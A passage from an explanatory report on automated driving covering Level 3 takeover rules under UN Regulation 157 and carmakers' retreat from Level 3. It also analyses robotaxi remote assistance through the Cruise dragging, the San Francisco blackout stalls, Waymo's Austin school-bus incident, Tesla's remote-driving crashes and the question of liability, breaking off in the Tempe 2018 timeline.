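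An adaptive budget also requires the car to judge how ready the driver is. Cameras can record where the driver is looking, and sensors in the wheel and pedals can detect hands and feet. Heart rate and other bodily signals might reveal fatigue or mental load, but Liang and colleagues class these measures as still emerging, partly because movement disturbs the readings.

Even an accurate reading of the driver would be incomplete, because the same person may be ready for one hazard and not another. In Azimi and colleagues' simulator study, the hazard mattered more than the mental task, and a pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than a stationary crash scene did. The car can also adjust the time it gives the driver only if it detects the need for a takeover early enough, which it can't do when another vehicle suddenly cuts in.

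### UN Regulation 157 at 130 km/h

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule for Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane-keeping systems on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited the systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself while bringing the car to an emergency stop.

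When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It must step up the warning within four seconds and keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car begins an automatic stop, called a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. The car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop at once.

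The table below shows how far a vehicle travels in each of these times. The 95 km/h column uses the top speed that Mercedes-Benz's system reached in Germany.

| | 60 km/h | 95 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in 2.72 seconds (average takeover) | 45 m | 72 m | 98 m |
| Distance in 10 seconds (earliest automatic stop) | 167 m | 264 m | 361 m |
| Distance in 25.7 seconds (slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton) | 428 m | 678 m | 928 m |
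| Braking to a halt at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 87 m | 163 m |
| Ten seconds at full speed, then braking | 201 m | 351 m | 524 m |

Suppose the slowest driver in the Southampton study is in a car travelling at 130 km/h when the system demands that they take over. If the car kept going at that speed, it would travel 928 metres before the driver took the wheel. Under the regulation, it can start braking after 361 metres and stop after 524, about 19 seconds after the demand. The driver would take the wheel nearly seven seconds after that, with the car stationary and its hazard lights flashing.

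For an event the system knows about in advance, such as the end of a motorway, it must ask the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, it must ask at least 524 metres ahead, or further if the car brakes gently. The ten-second minimum wait before the car begins to stop does not include the time it takes to stop.

An unexpected closure leaves less time. If the system first detects the cones at 250 metres, it needs the last 163 metres to stop without exceeding the normal braking limit. The woman with her notes has about 2.4 seconds before the car must begin to brake, whatever she does. The regulation requires the system to be able to stop behind a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, and allows it to brake harder in an emergency. In the usual simulator experiment, by contrast, the car crashes unless the person acts. A car that meets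 the regulation should depend much less on how quickly the driver responds, provided that it detects the closure.

The United Nations rule also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The system must have detected at least two signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it has not, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues a transition demand. The car then waits ten seconds before it begins to stop, so a driver who falls asleep could travel for 55 seconds, or almost two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it does. The system is driving throughout, so this is dangerous mainly if a severe failure happens during that time.

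The regulation protects drivers who respond slowly better than those who take over too quickly. During a transition demand, the system can switch off once the driver holds the wheel and appears attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead or in a mirror is enough to count as attentive. A driver can meet these conditions within two seconds and still have little idea of the traffic. The car may not then switch automatically to another mode that steers or controls speed, although emergency braking stays on. A driver who grabs the wheel in a fright therefore takes on the whole driving task, possibly before understanding the traffic. No camera can confirm that a person has understood a scene, but the rule could require the driver to look both ahead and in the mirrors before the system switches off.

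Even after a system is approved under the regulation, each country must permit it in its own law. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, but S&P Global, a market analyst, wrote in April 2026 that only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had permitted the 130 km/h version. The broader UN rules for automated driving systems, number 185, came out in June. GlobalAutoRegs notes that their fallback requirements changed shortly before adoption.

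### Whether to skip Level 3

Carmakers pursuing Level 3 mostly talk about the time it would free up for drivers. Ford's Doug Field told Reuters, in the TimesLIVE report, that the company could "start saving them time immediately" and do so affordably. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, suggested drivers could catch up on work or a favourite TV show, according to Axios' *GM plans "eyes-off" self-driving car system in AI advancement* (2025).

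A better argument is that Level 3 makes it clearer than Level 2 who is driving. For example, under the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, cars approved to Regulation 157 for use in the United Kingdom should count as self-driving, though the agency still decides case by case. In British law, self-driving means that nobody needs to monitor the car.

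The arrangement also suits people better, because they respond to an alarm instead of keeping watch for long periods. But the division between machine and person is clear only until the system asks the person to take over. For about ten seconds after that, the machine is still driving while the person is supposed to be taking over, which also complicates liability. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, takes a sensible middle position in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It argues that responsibility should not pass to users while the system drives, and that regulators should make the fallback user's role clear.

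Some critics consider the handover unworkable or unsafe. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who put the minimum at six seconds, objects in the TimesLIVE report that a Level 3 system must detect that it needs a person, warn them and keep driving until they respond. He thinks it makes more sense to offer Level 4 in enough conditions to be useful.

Some drivers respond very slowly or not at all, which strengthens this objection. As Philip Koopman argued, a safe Level 3 car must therefore also be able to stop when nobody responds. A car that can foresee its limits, drive on for ten seconds and then stop safely does nearly everything that Level 4 requires. The remaining requirement is to reach a minimal risk condition every time, even after a serious fault.

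That remainder can be expensive, because it may require a second set of brakes and steering and far more evidence that the car can cope with rare events. A car in a traffic jam at 60 km/h can stop in its lane at fairly low risk, so a Level 3 system for jams is a reasonable product for a maker that can't yet manage the rest. Stopping in a live lane at 130 km/h is much more dangerous, so the case for going straight to Level 4 is stronger there.

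Even if Level 3 were skipped, people would still have to take over from the system. A Level 4 motorway feature hands the car back at the exit, and someone who has been asleep or reading still has to regain a picture of the traffic. But a slow response at Level 4 should lead only to a missed exit or a wait on the shoulder, so the car can give a minute's notice and keep control if the person seems unfit to drive.

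GM now says it is taking this route. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) quotes Anderson as saying, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." Anderson distinguishes systems that need a human ready to take over from those that don't, and says GM will build a system that is safe "without continuous supervision". A Level 3 system doesn't need continuous supervision either, so that phrase doesn't show that GM's system will go beyond Level 3. That depends on what the car does when its owner sleeps through a request to take over. GM's test vehicles have duplicate steering, braking and low-voltage power, which a car would need to handle a part failure without human help.

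### The commercial record

Few people have been able to buy a Level 3 car, and by late 2026 the early sellers were leaving the market. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* describes how the two German carmakers withdrew, and TechInsights' *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026) covers the trials in China.

| Company | Level 3 or eyes-off system | Position |
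|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Drive Pilot, motorways up to 95 km/h | Paused in 2026, with an upgraded version planned in a few years |
| BMW | Personal Pilot L3, motorways up to 60 km/h | Dropped from the 7 Series in its 2026 update |
| Stellantis | AutoDrive | Shelved in 2025 before launch |
| Arcfox (BAIC) and Chang'an | Low-speed driving in a single lane | Public-road trials in China under tight rules |
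| Ford | Eyes-off system for affordable electric models | Planned from 2028 |
| GM | Eyes-off motorway driving, first in the Cadillac Escalade IQ | Planned for 2028, without the Level 3 label |

These companies gave mainly commercial reasons for withdrawing. According to a McKinsey survey cited by TimesLIVE, a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. John Krafcik, a former head of Waymo, said of Level 3 that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze".

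BMW charged €6,000 for Personal Pilot, which let drivers look away from the road on the motorway, but only in slow traffic. Its newer Level 2 package costs €1,450 in the iX3 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, as long as they watch the road. BMW can offer this package in 60 countries, according to electrive. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand for Level 3 was too low to make it profitable, according to S&P Global.

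None of the three companies blamed crashes or failed takeovers, and S&P Global judged that the early systems worked technically. The companies' withdrawal is therefore not evidence that Level 3 is dangerous, but the lack of reported trouble is only weak evidence that it is safe, because few cars had the systems and they operated mostly in slow traffic and good weather.

Safety and cost are hard to separate completely. Limiting the system to low speeds and fair weather made the driving task manageable for it, but also made the product unattractive. Stellantis cited the difficulty of validation, which is the cost of showing that a system is safe. Liability also involves both safety and cost, because a maker that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to keep the operating conditions narrow.

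The Chinese trials don't yet show that a market exists. TechInsights describes them as a policy tool to support the later development of Level 4, not as commercial launches.

Because of the retreat, a BMW owner who could have looked away in a traffic jam at 60 km/h now gets a system they must supervise closely at more than twice that speed. The new system is cheaper for the maker and more useful to the buyer, but it brings back the vigilance problem that Level 3 was supposed to remove.

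Ford and GM are trying to widen the market for these systems. Ford is aiming at cheaper cars, and GM intends to expand from the Escalade IQ to its best-selling pickups and large SUVs, although Walford reports no date or price for that expansion. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, says that its test vehicles covered more than five million miles on American roads in eight months. GM could learn a good deal from that testing about how well the system drives, but little about how a new owner absorbed in a film will respond to the first takeover request in months.

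## Driverless vehicles that stop or ask a remote person for help

A robotaxi has nobody on board who can take the wheel, so a takeover request would be useless. When its ADS meets something it can't handle, there are three possible responses. The vehicle can bring itself to a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over or stopping in its lane. A remote assistant can give advice while the ADS keeps doing the driving. Or a remote driver can take control and move the vehicle. One response often leads to another. For example, a car may stop, wait for advice that doesn't solve the problem, and then stay there until an employee arrives to drive it away.

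Companies treat stopping as the safe default. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote staff work. The self-driving lorry company Aurora replied that a lorry whose request for help went unanswered would still make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox gave similar assurances. A stopped car is fairly safe on a quiet street, but two events in San Francisco went very differently.

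### When stopping does harm

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco began to cross a junction after the signal had turned against her. Oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she stopped in the path of a Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph. She ended up in the next lane, in front of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the next few seconds in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using reports that Cruise had commissioned.

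| Time from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.78 seconds before | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds after | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts moving again, to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote assistants in Arizona connect while the car is pulling over |
| 5.8 seconds | Its wheels slip against her body, and the car begins to slow |
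| 8.8 seconds | It comes to rest with a rear tyre on her legs |

The car dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she survived with severe injuries. Braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the impact, but the dragging was a separate failure. The software had lost track of her and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to respond to side impacts by leaving the traffic lane and reaching a minimal risk condition. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

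Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, does not have to carry the least possible risk. The Cruise car was already stationary 1.78 seconds after the impact, and staying there would have been much safer than looking for a better place to stop.

The investigators gave no reason for the pull-over rule beyond the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have been responding to months of complaints about robotaxis blocking the road, including dozens from the city's emergency services. If so, the company had to weigh obstructing traffic after a collision against the risk that a moving car might run over someone its sensors had missed. Koopman proposes making the car wait for remote confirmation before it moves after a crash with a pedestrian. The car requested help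 that night but didn't wait for a reply. The remote assistants could see and hear on the video that it had hit someone, so a pause of a few seconds might have been enough.

The remote staff could still have helped after the car came to rest. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, and a bystander did so about two minutes after the crash. Rescuers then asked the remote centre over the car's voice link to immobilise the car so that they could free the woman.

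Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. According to a review that Cruise commissioned and published, its staff played or tried to play the full video for regulators but did not mention the dragging. The reviewers did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped operating on public roads for months.

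On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledged that so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

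The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, put the number of Waymo stoppages at almost 1,600. This count can't be converted into a failure rate, because a car may have stopped more than once, or somewhere other than a dark traffic signal. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported from a city hearing in March that some of the stalled cars blocked emergency crews and public transport. In early January, the company still would not give a count of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

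Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout stalls looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right. Waiting for an answer at a dark junction was defensible for each car, but hundreds of cars did it at once and there were too few people to answer them.

The definition of a minimal risk condition covers the risk of a crash but not this kind of harm, so a robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine may fully satisfy it. Regulators have begun to look at the wider effect, and in July 2026 NHTSA sent a letter about driverless vehicles that block emergency services.

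### Who does the driving during remote help

Remote assistance and remote driving can look alike to a bystander, because in both, a stuck car starts moving after a person in an office does something at a screen. The arrangement is remote assistance if the ADS performs the dynamic driving task and remote driving if the person does, whatever the company calls it.

Waymo uses remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* describes how it works. Suppose a car reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an odd pattern. The ADS sends a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close. An assistant sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The assistant can then do one of several things:

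- answer the question, for instance by marking a lane as closed
- ask the car to use a particular lane
- draw a path for the car to consider, which in one example led into a private driveway to make room for a truck

The ADS checks the assistant's answer against what it detects and can reject it. In its letter to Markey, Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says the vast majority of requests are resolved before an assistant answers. After handling a request, the assistant returns to a pool and takes the next one, which may come from a car in another city.

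Remote assistants do not watch the cars continuously, so they avoid the vigilance problem of the Level 2 driver. But each request shows them a street they were not following, and they have seconds to understand it. This is easier when the car has already stopped than in a takeover at motorway speed, because the assistant can wait to answer until they understand the scene. However, Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and a queue of waiting cars adds pressure.

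Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a fast lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and confirmed that it followed industry guidance, including the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. The audit supports Waymo's account of who does the driving. It covered training and working practices, but Waymo has not published any figure from the audit for how often its agents give the right answer.

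### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla lets its remote operators drive the car, which the company described in a letter to Markey as a last resort for rare cases. An operator can take control only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This allows the operator to move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for an employee or a police officer to reach it.

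By October 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) adds two from August.

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
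| January 2026, Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV, in a narrow gap beside a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | About 1 mph |

Lambert stresses that all five remote takeovers in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. The same would be true of any company's crash reports, because they leave out takeovers that go well. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can say what share of takeovers end in a crash.

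*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog, still counted five crashes with a remote operator driving among Tesla's 43 in late November. It notes that in four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Remote drivers therefore have to handle difficult situations, such as dead ends and narrow gaps, through cameras and without feeling the kerb or the slope. However, a person in the driver's seat might also have hit the hidden stump.

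The same blog found no remote driving at the time of a crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Both companies say they don't drive their cars remotely, so the finding shows only that large fleets can operate without remote drivers, not that these companies' staff are better at remote driving. Without remote drivers, some cars stay where they stopped until someone fetches them.

Tesla's speed limit reduces the harm because a moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed. At 10 mph, a car has 16% of the energy it has at 25 mph. But the Cruise robotaxi never exceeded 7.7 mph while it dragged the pedestrian. A low speed limit does little to protect someone the operator can't see, and after a collision that person may be beside the car or under it.

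The way Tesla records these crashes is also a problem. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported all five with the ADS "verified engaged", and two of the reports left the remote operator field unmarked. In its account of the Houston crash, Tesla calls the person a "remote assistance operator". Anyone who counts crashes using only the standard fields would blame the software for crashes that a person caused and underestimate how often people drive the vehicles.

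### How many cars one assistant covers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures from any company. In February 2026 about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. The fleet drove four million miles in a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent worked. If cars in service average 15 mph in city traffic, including waits, they take about 23 hours to drive 340 miles, so each agent on duty corresponds to about 23 cars on the road.

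Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives 43, which overstates the ratio because many of the vehicles are charging, being cleaned at a depot or parked at any moment. The 15 mph figure is a guess, and the estimate changes with it, from 34 cars per agent at 10 mph to 17 at 20 mph. Some of the 70 agents belong to Waymo's Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, the police and towing, so fewer than 70 may be free to answer an ordinary question. But not every request concerns the road, because agents also do simple jobs such as checking whether a car is clean.

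Neither ratio is a good measure of safety, because no agent has a fixed set of cars. It matters more whether requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose an agent takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Seventy agents could then answer 140 requests a minute, and 100 requests a minute would cause almost no waiting. If a blackout raised the number to 200, the queue would grow by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars would be waiting, and the next car to ask would wait more than four minutes. These numbers are invented, since Waymo keeps its request rate secret, but the San Francisco backlog must have built up in a similar way.

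A company can prepare for this by making its cars less dependent on confirmation, keeping staff in reserve or taking cars off the road. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This is sensible if the company acts before the streets fill up, because a car already waiting at a dark junction can't easily leave.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that San Francisco Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected at the March hearing to Waymo's reliance on people in the Philippines to assess an emergency in the city. A Waymo product director replied that their location made no difference. The director is probably right about the blackout, because distance adds only a fraction of a second, while a queue for remote help delays cars by minutes.

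### The school bus in Austin

Drivers going in either direction on an undivided road in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then passed the bus while students were boarding.

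The car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

Human drivers did no better that morning. Besides the Waymo, five ordinary passenger cars passed the bus. Three passed in the lane beside the bus after the Waymo had stopped, and a fourth passed in the Waymo's direction before the agent replied. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it might have been one of the few to obey the law if the agent had not replied.

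The January incident was one of a series. Austin's school district had been reporting Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses since the start of the school year, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025. On 10 December, Waymo told the agency it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The January incident happened a month later, and another, involving a bus on a special-needs route, followed on 14 January. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, two fixes failed. The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours, but the company refused.

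Koopman estimates that Waymo's record with school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis and doesn't show the calculation. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record violations, so more become known there than in most cities. But the cameras also record human drivers, so a proper comparison would need only the number of times each kind of driver met a stopped bus. A robotaxi fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still fail to stop for school buses.

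In Austin, the remote agent who answered the car's question incorrectly in effect made the decision to pass a bus full of children. Waymo describes remote assistance as advice that the automated driving system (ADS) may refuse, and says it isn't meant for avoiding collisions in real time. But the ADS requested help because it was uncertain about a fact, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

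Suppose that remote agents wrongly answer "No" for one stopped bus in 100, and that the software alone would wrongly decide to proceed for one in ten. If the agent's answer alone determines whether the car proceeds, the car illegally passes one bus in 100. If the car may proceed only when both the agent and the software find the way clear, and their mistakes are independent, it illegally passes one in 1,000. The second rule makes the agent an additional safeguard, while the first lets the agent override the software just when it has taken the cautious option.

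Under the second rule, cars would sometimes wait behind a parked bus with no children near it. That delay seems well worth accepting, because a wrong "Yes" holds the car up for a minute or two, while a wrong "No" could kill a child. Waymo could also require a second agent to confirm a "No", or have the car wait until it no longer detects red lights or a stop arm. Mistakes by people and software are probably not fully independent, though. The agent sees the street through the car's own cameras, so low sun or a parked van could hide the stop arm from both.

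The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have misread the picture, seen too little of the bus, or answered too quickly, and each would call for a different remedy.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office examined the seven companies' replies and follow-up correspondence from March 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. They were more open about where those staff work and, in most cases, about connection delays.

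| Company | Whether remote staff may drive | One-way delay | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas and California |
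| Waymo | No | 150 milliseconds within the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst | United States |

#### Intervention rates

Waymo argued that the number of requests is "not material" to how well its system performs, because the cars resolve most of them unaided. May Mobility said that companies count sessions differently, so the figures could mislead. Several companies also called the numbers trade secrets. Motional came closest to an answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Those are shares of an unknown total, so they don't show whether the total has gone up or down.

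Waymo's point about raw requests is fair, but Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, a figure that would exclude requests the cars resolve themselves. A common definition would address May Mobility's objection. Without such numbers, outsiders can't tell a fleet that asks for help once a day from one that asks at every third junction, or predict how either would handle a blackout.

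#### Latency

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote person. The distance the car covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the latency.

| One-way delay | At 10 mph | At 25 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 0.4 m | 1.1 m | 2.9 m |
| 250 milliseconds | 1.1 m | 2.8 m | 7.3 m |
| 300 milliseconds | 1.3 m | 3.4 m | 8.7 m |
| 500 milliseconds | 2.2 m | 5.6 m | 14.5 m |

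Remote driving adds a delay in each direction, as the picture travels to the office and the command travels back. If each trip takes 150 milliseconds and the driver needs one second to react, a car moving at 10 mph covers 5.8 metres before the brakes respond, compared with 4.5 metres with the same driver on board. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Latency matters most for Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff may drive remotely, but Tesla gave no figure. It says that its system checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands.

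Delay is unlikely to explain all of Tesla's crashes. At 0.4 mph, the speed of the Dallas collision, a car moves nine centimetres in half a second. That could matter in the tight gap between the mixer and the SUV, but a poor view of the car's sides seems at least as likely a cause.

The ADS has to handle sudden danger alone because remote assistants can't respond in time, and no company claims that they can. In the Cruise crash, the assistants connected quickly, within five seconds, but the car had already been dragging the pedestrian for about three. Markey's office therefore overstates the danger of delay in remote assistance when it warns that every millisecond counts for a car that suddenly needs guidance. An assistant takes seconds to read a scene and answer, so another 100 milliseconds of transmission delay makes little difference. The greater risk with slow advice is that the street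 changes in the meantime, and safety then depends on the car detecting the change.

#### Licences and overseas staff

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones, and Waymo says it trains them on American road rules. Markey's office considers this an unprecedented safety risk and also worries about cybersecurity and foreign law. Waymo replies that its Event Response Team in the United States handles the most complex tasks. It also says that network distance matters more than geographic distance, but its own figures partly contradict this, since the delay is two-thirds longer for overseas agents than for those in the United States.

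Knowledge of local rules matters when the question is about a school bus, but the Austin case is weak support for Markey's complaint about overseas staff. His office asks whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The car was standing still, and the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is shorter than it is overseas. The agent was already in the United States, so moving every job there would not have prevented the mistake.

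#### Dangerous advice

Nearly all the companies that replied said the automated driving system would refuse unsafe guidance. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on advice that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office cites the Austin school bus as a counterexample, and its argument is strong on this point. A car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist it has detected, but it can't reject a wrong answer about something it failed to identify, and that failure is usually why it asked for help.

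### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, so companies set most of their own rules on training, shifts and acceptable delay. May Mobility's assistants work under seven hours a day and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts.

California regulates remote assistance more than most states do. Zoox told Senator Markey that its training meets the California DMV's requirements for remote staff, and Nuro said that the DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. From July 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, also lets emergency officials order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. These orders should keep more robotaxis from driving into a fire scene, but they would help less with a car that has already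 stalled there and is waiting for a remote assistant to respond.

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have a "technical supervisor" (*Technische Aufsicht*), who must be a natural person. This remote supervisor does not drive and need not watch the vehicle constantly. The supervisor's duties begin when the vehicle signals that it needs them.

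Suppose a German robotaxi finds a lorry unloading in its lane and could pass only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle must first put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to decide whether to approve it. Even after approval, the vehicle must check the manoeuvre and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone. The supervisor must be able to switch off the autonomous function at any time. After a stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take steps to keep traffic safe. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop by itself.

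This is technically close to what Waymo does, and it has the same weakness that the school bus exposed, because the vehicle can refuse to do something dangerous only if it recognises the danger. The German rules are better on what happens after a stop, because the Act makes a named person responsible for making the scene safe. At Cruise, people watched a video of a collision with a pedestrian and apparently nobody called an ambulance. But the Act doesn't say how many vehicles one supervisor may look after, so a city-wide blackout could still leave hundreds of cars waiting for a handful of people.

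## Who answers for a crash

A remote agent told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals, which helped cause the car to pass the bus illegally. If the car had hit a child, people would have asked who was responsible, and that question could have had four different meanings.

### Four questions behind one word

Suppose a healthy man faints at the wheel for the first time in his life and his car hits a cyclist. He caused the crash, since it would not have happened if he had stayed conscious. He isn't morally to blame, because he had no warning and could not steer after fainting. He has probably committed no crime either, because a prosecutor would have to prove conduct that fits a defined offence. Even so, in Germany the car owner's insurer would pay for the cyclist's injuries, whether or not anyone was at fault. In England the cyclist would normally have to prove negligence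 to be compensated, and would probably fail.

A crash can have many causes, and several people can share the blame. Criminal liability applies to fewer people and requires stronger proof. The law may also require the car's owner or insurer to pay, even if they did nothing wrong.

Blame usually depends on control and knowledge. People should answer for a harm if they could have prevented it and knew, or ought to have known, that it might happen. Aristotle similarly excused people who acted under force or in ignorance. The driver of an ordinary car usually has both control and knowledge, but with automation a person can have one without the other.

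The supervisor of a Level 2 system can brake at any time but may not know when they will need to, especially if the manual leaves out one of the system's limits, as Ford's did. At Level 3, the user may look away from the road, so they know little about the traffic when they have to take over. The passenger in a Level 4 robotaxi has neither control nor knowledge. The company has both, spread among the engineers who set the braking rules, the managers who chose the roads and the remote staff who respond to the car's requests for help.

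In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harms that no person can fairly be held responsible for, because no one had enough knowledge and control. He was thinking of machines that learn, whose behavior their makers can't fully predict. But a maker can be at fault without predicting the exact mistake. A company that puts a learning system on public roads knows that it will make some mistakes, and decides what safeguards will catch them. True gaps are probably rarer than the idea suggests. Where one does exist, an insurer can still compensate the victim without anyone being to blame.

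### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall too easily on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator instead protects the technology, taking the blame as the nearest person despite having had "limited control" over what the system did. This can happen by accident or by design.

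One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also decided against shutting down the reactor to fix a pipe that had been giving trouble for weeks. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

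The idea combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that the person had little real control, and the second is that blame fell on that person instead of on others who had more control.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo SUV with an automated driving system that Uber was developing hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

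| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving | Looking down |
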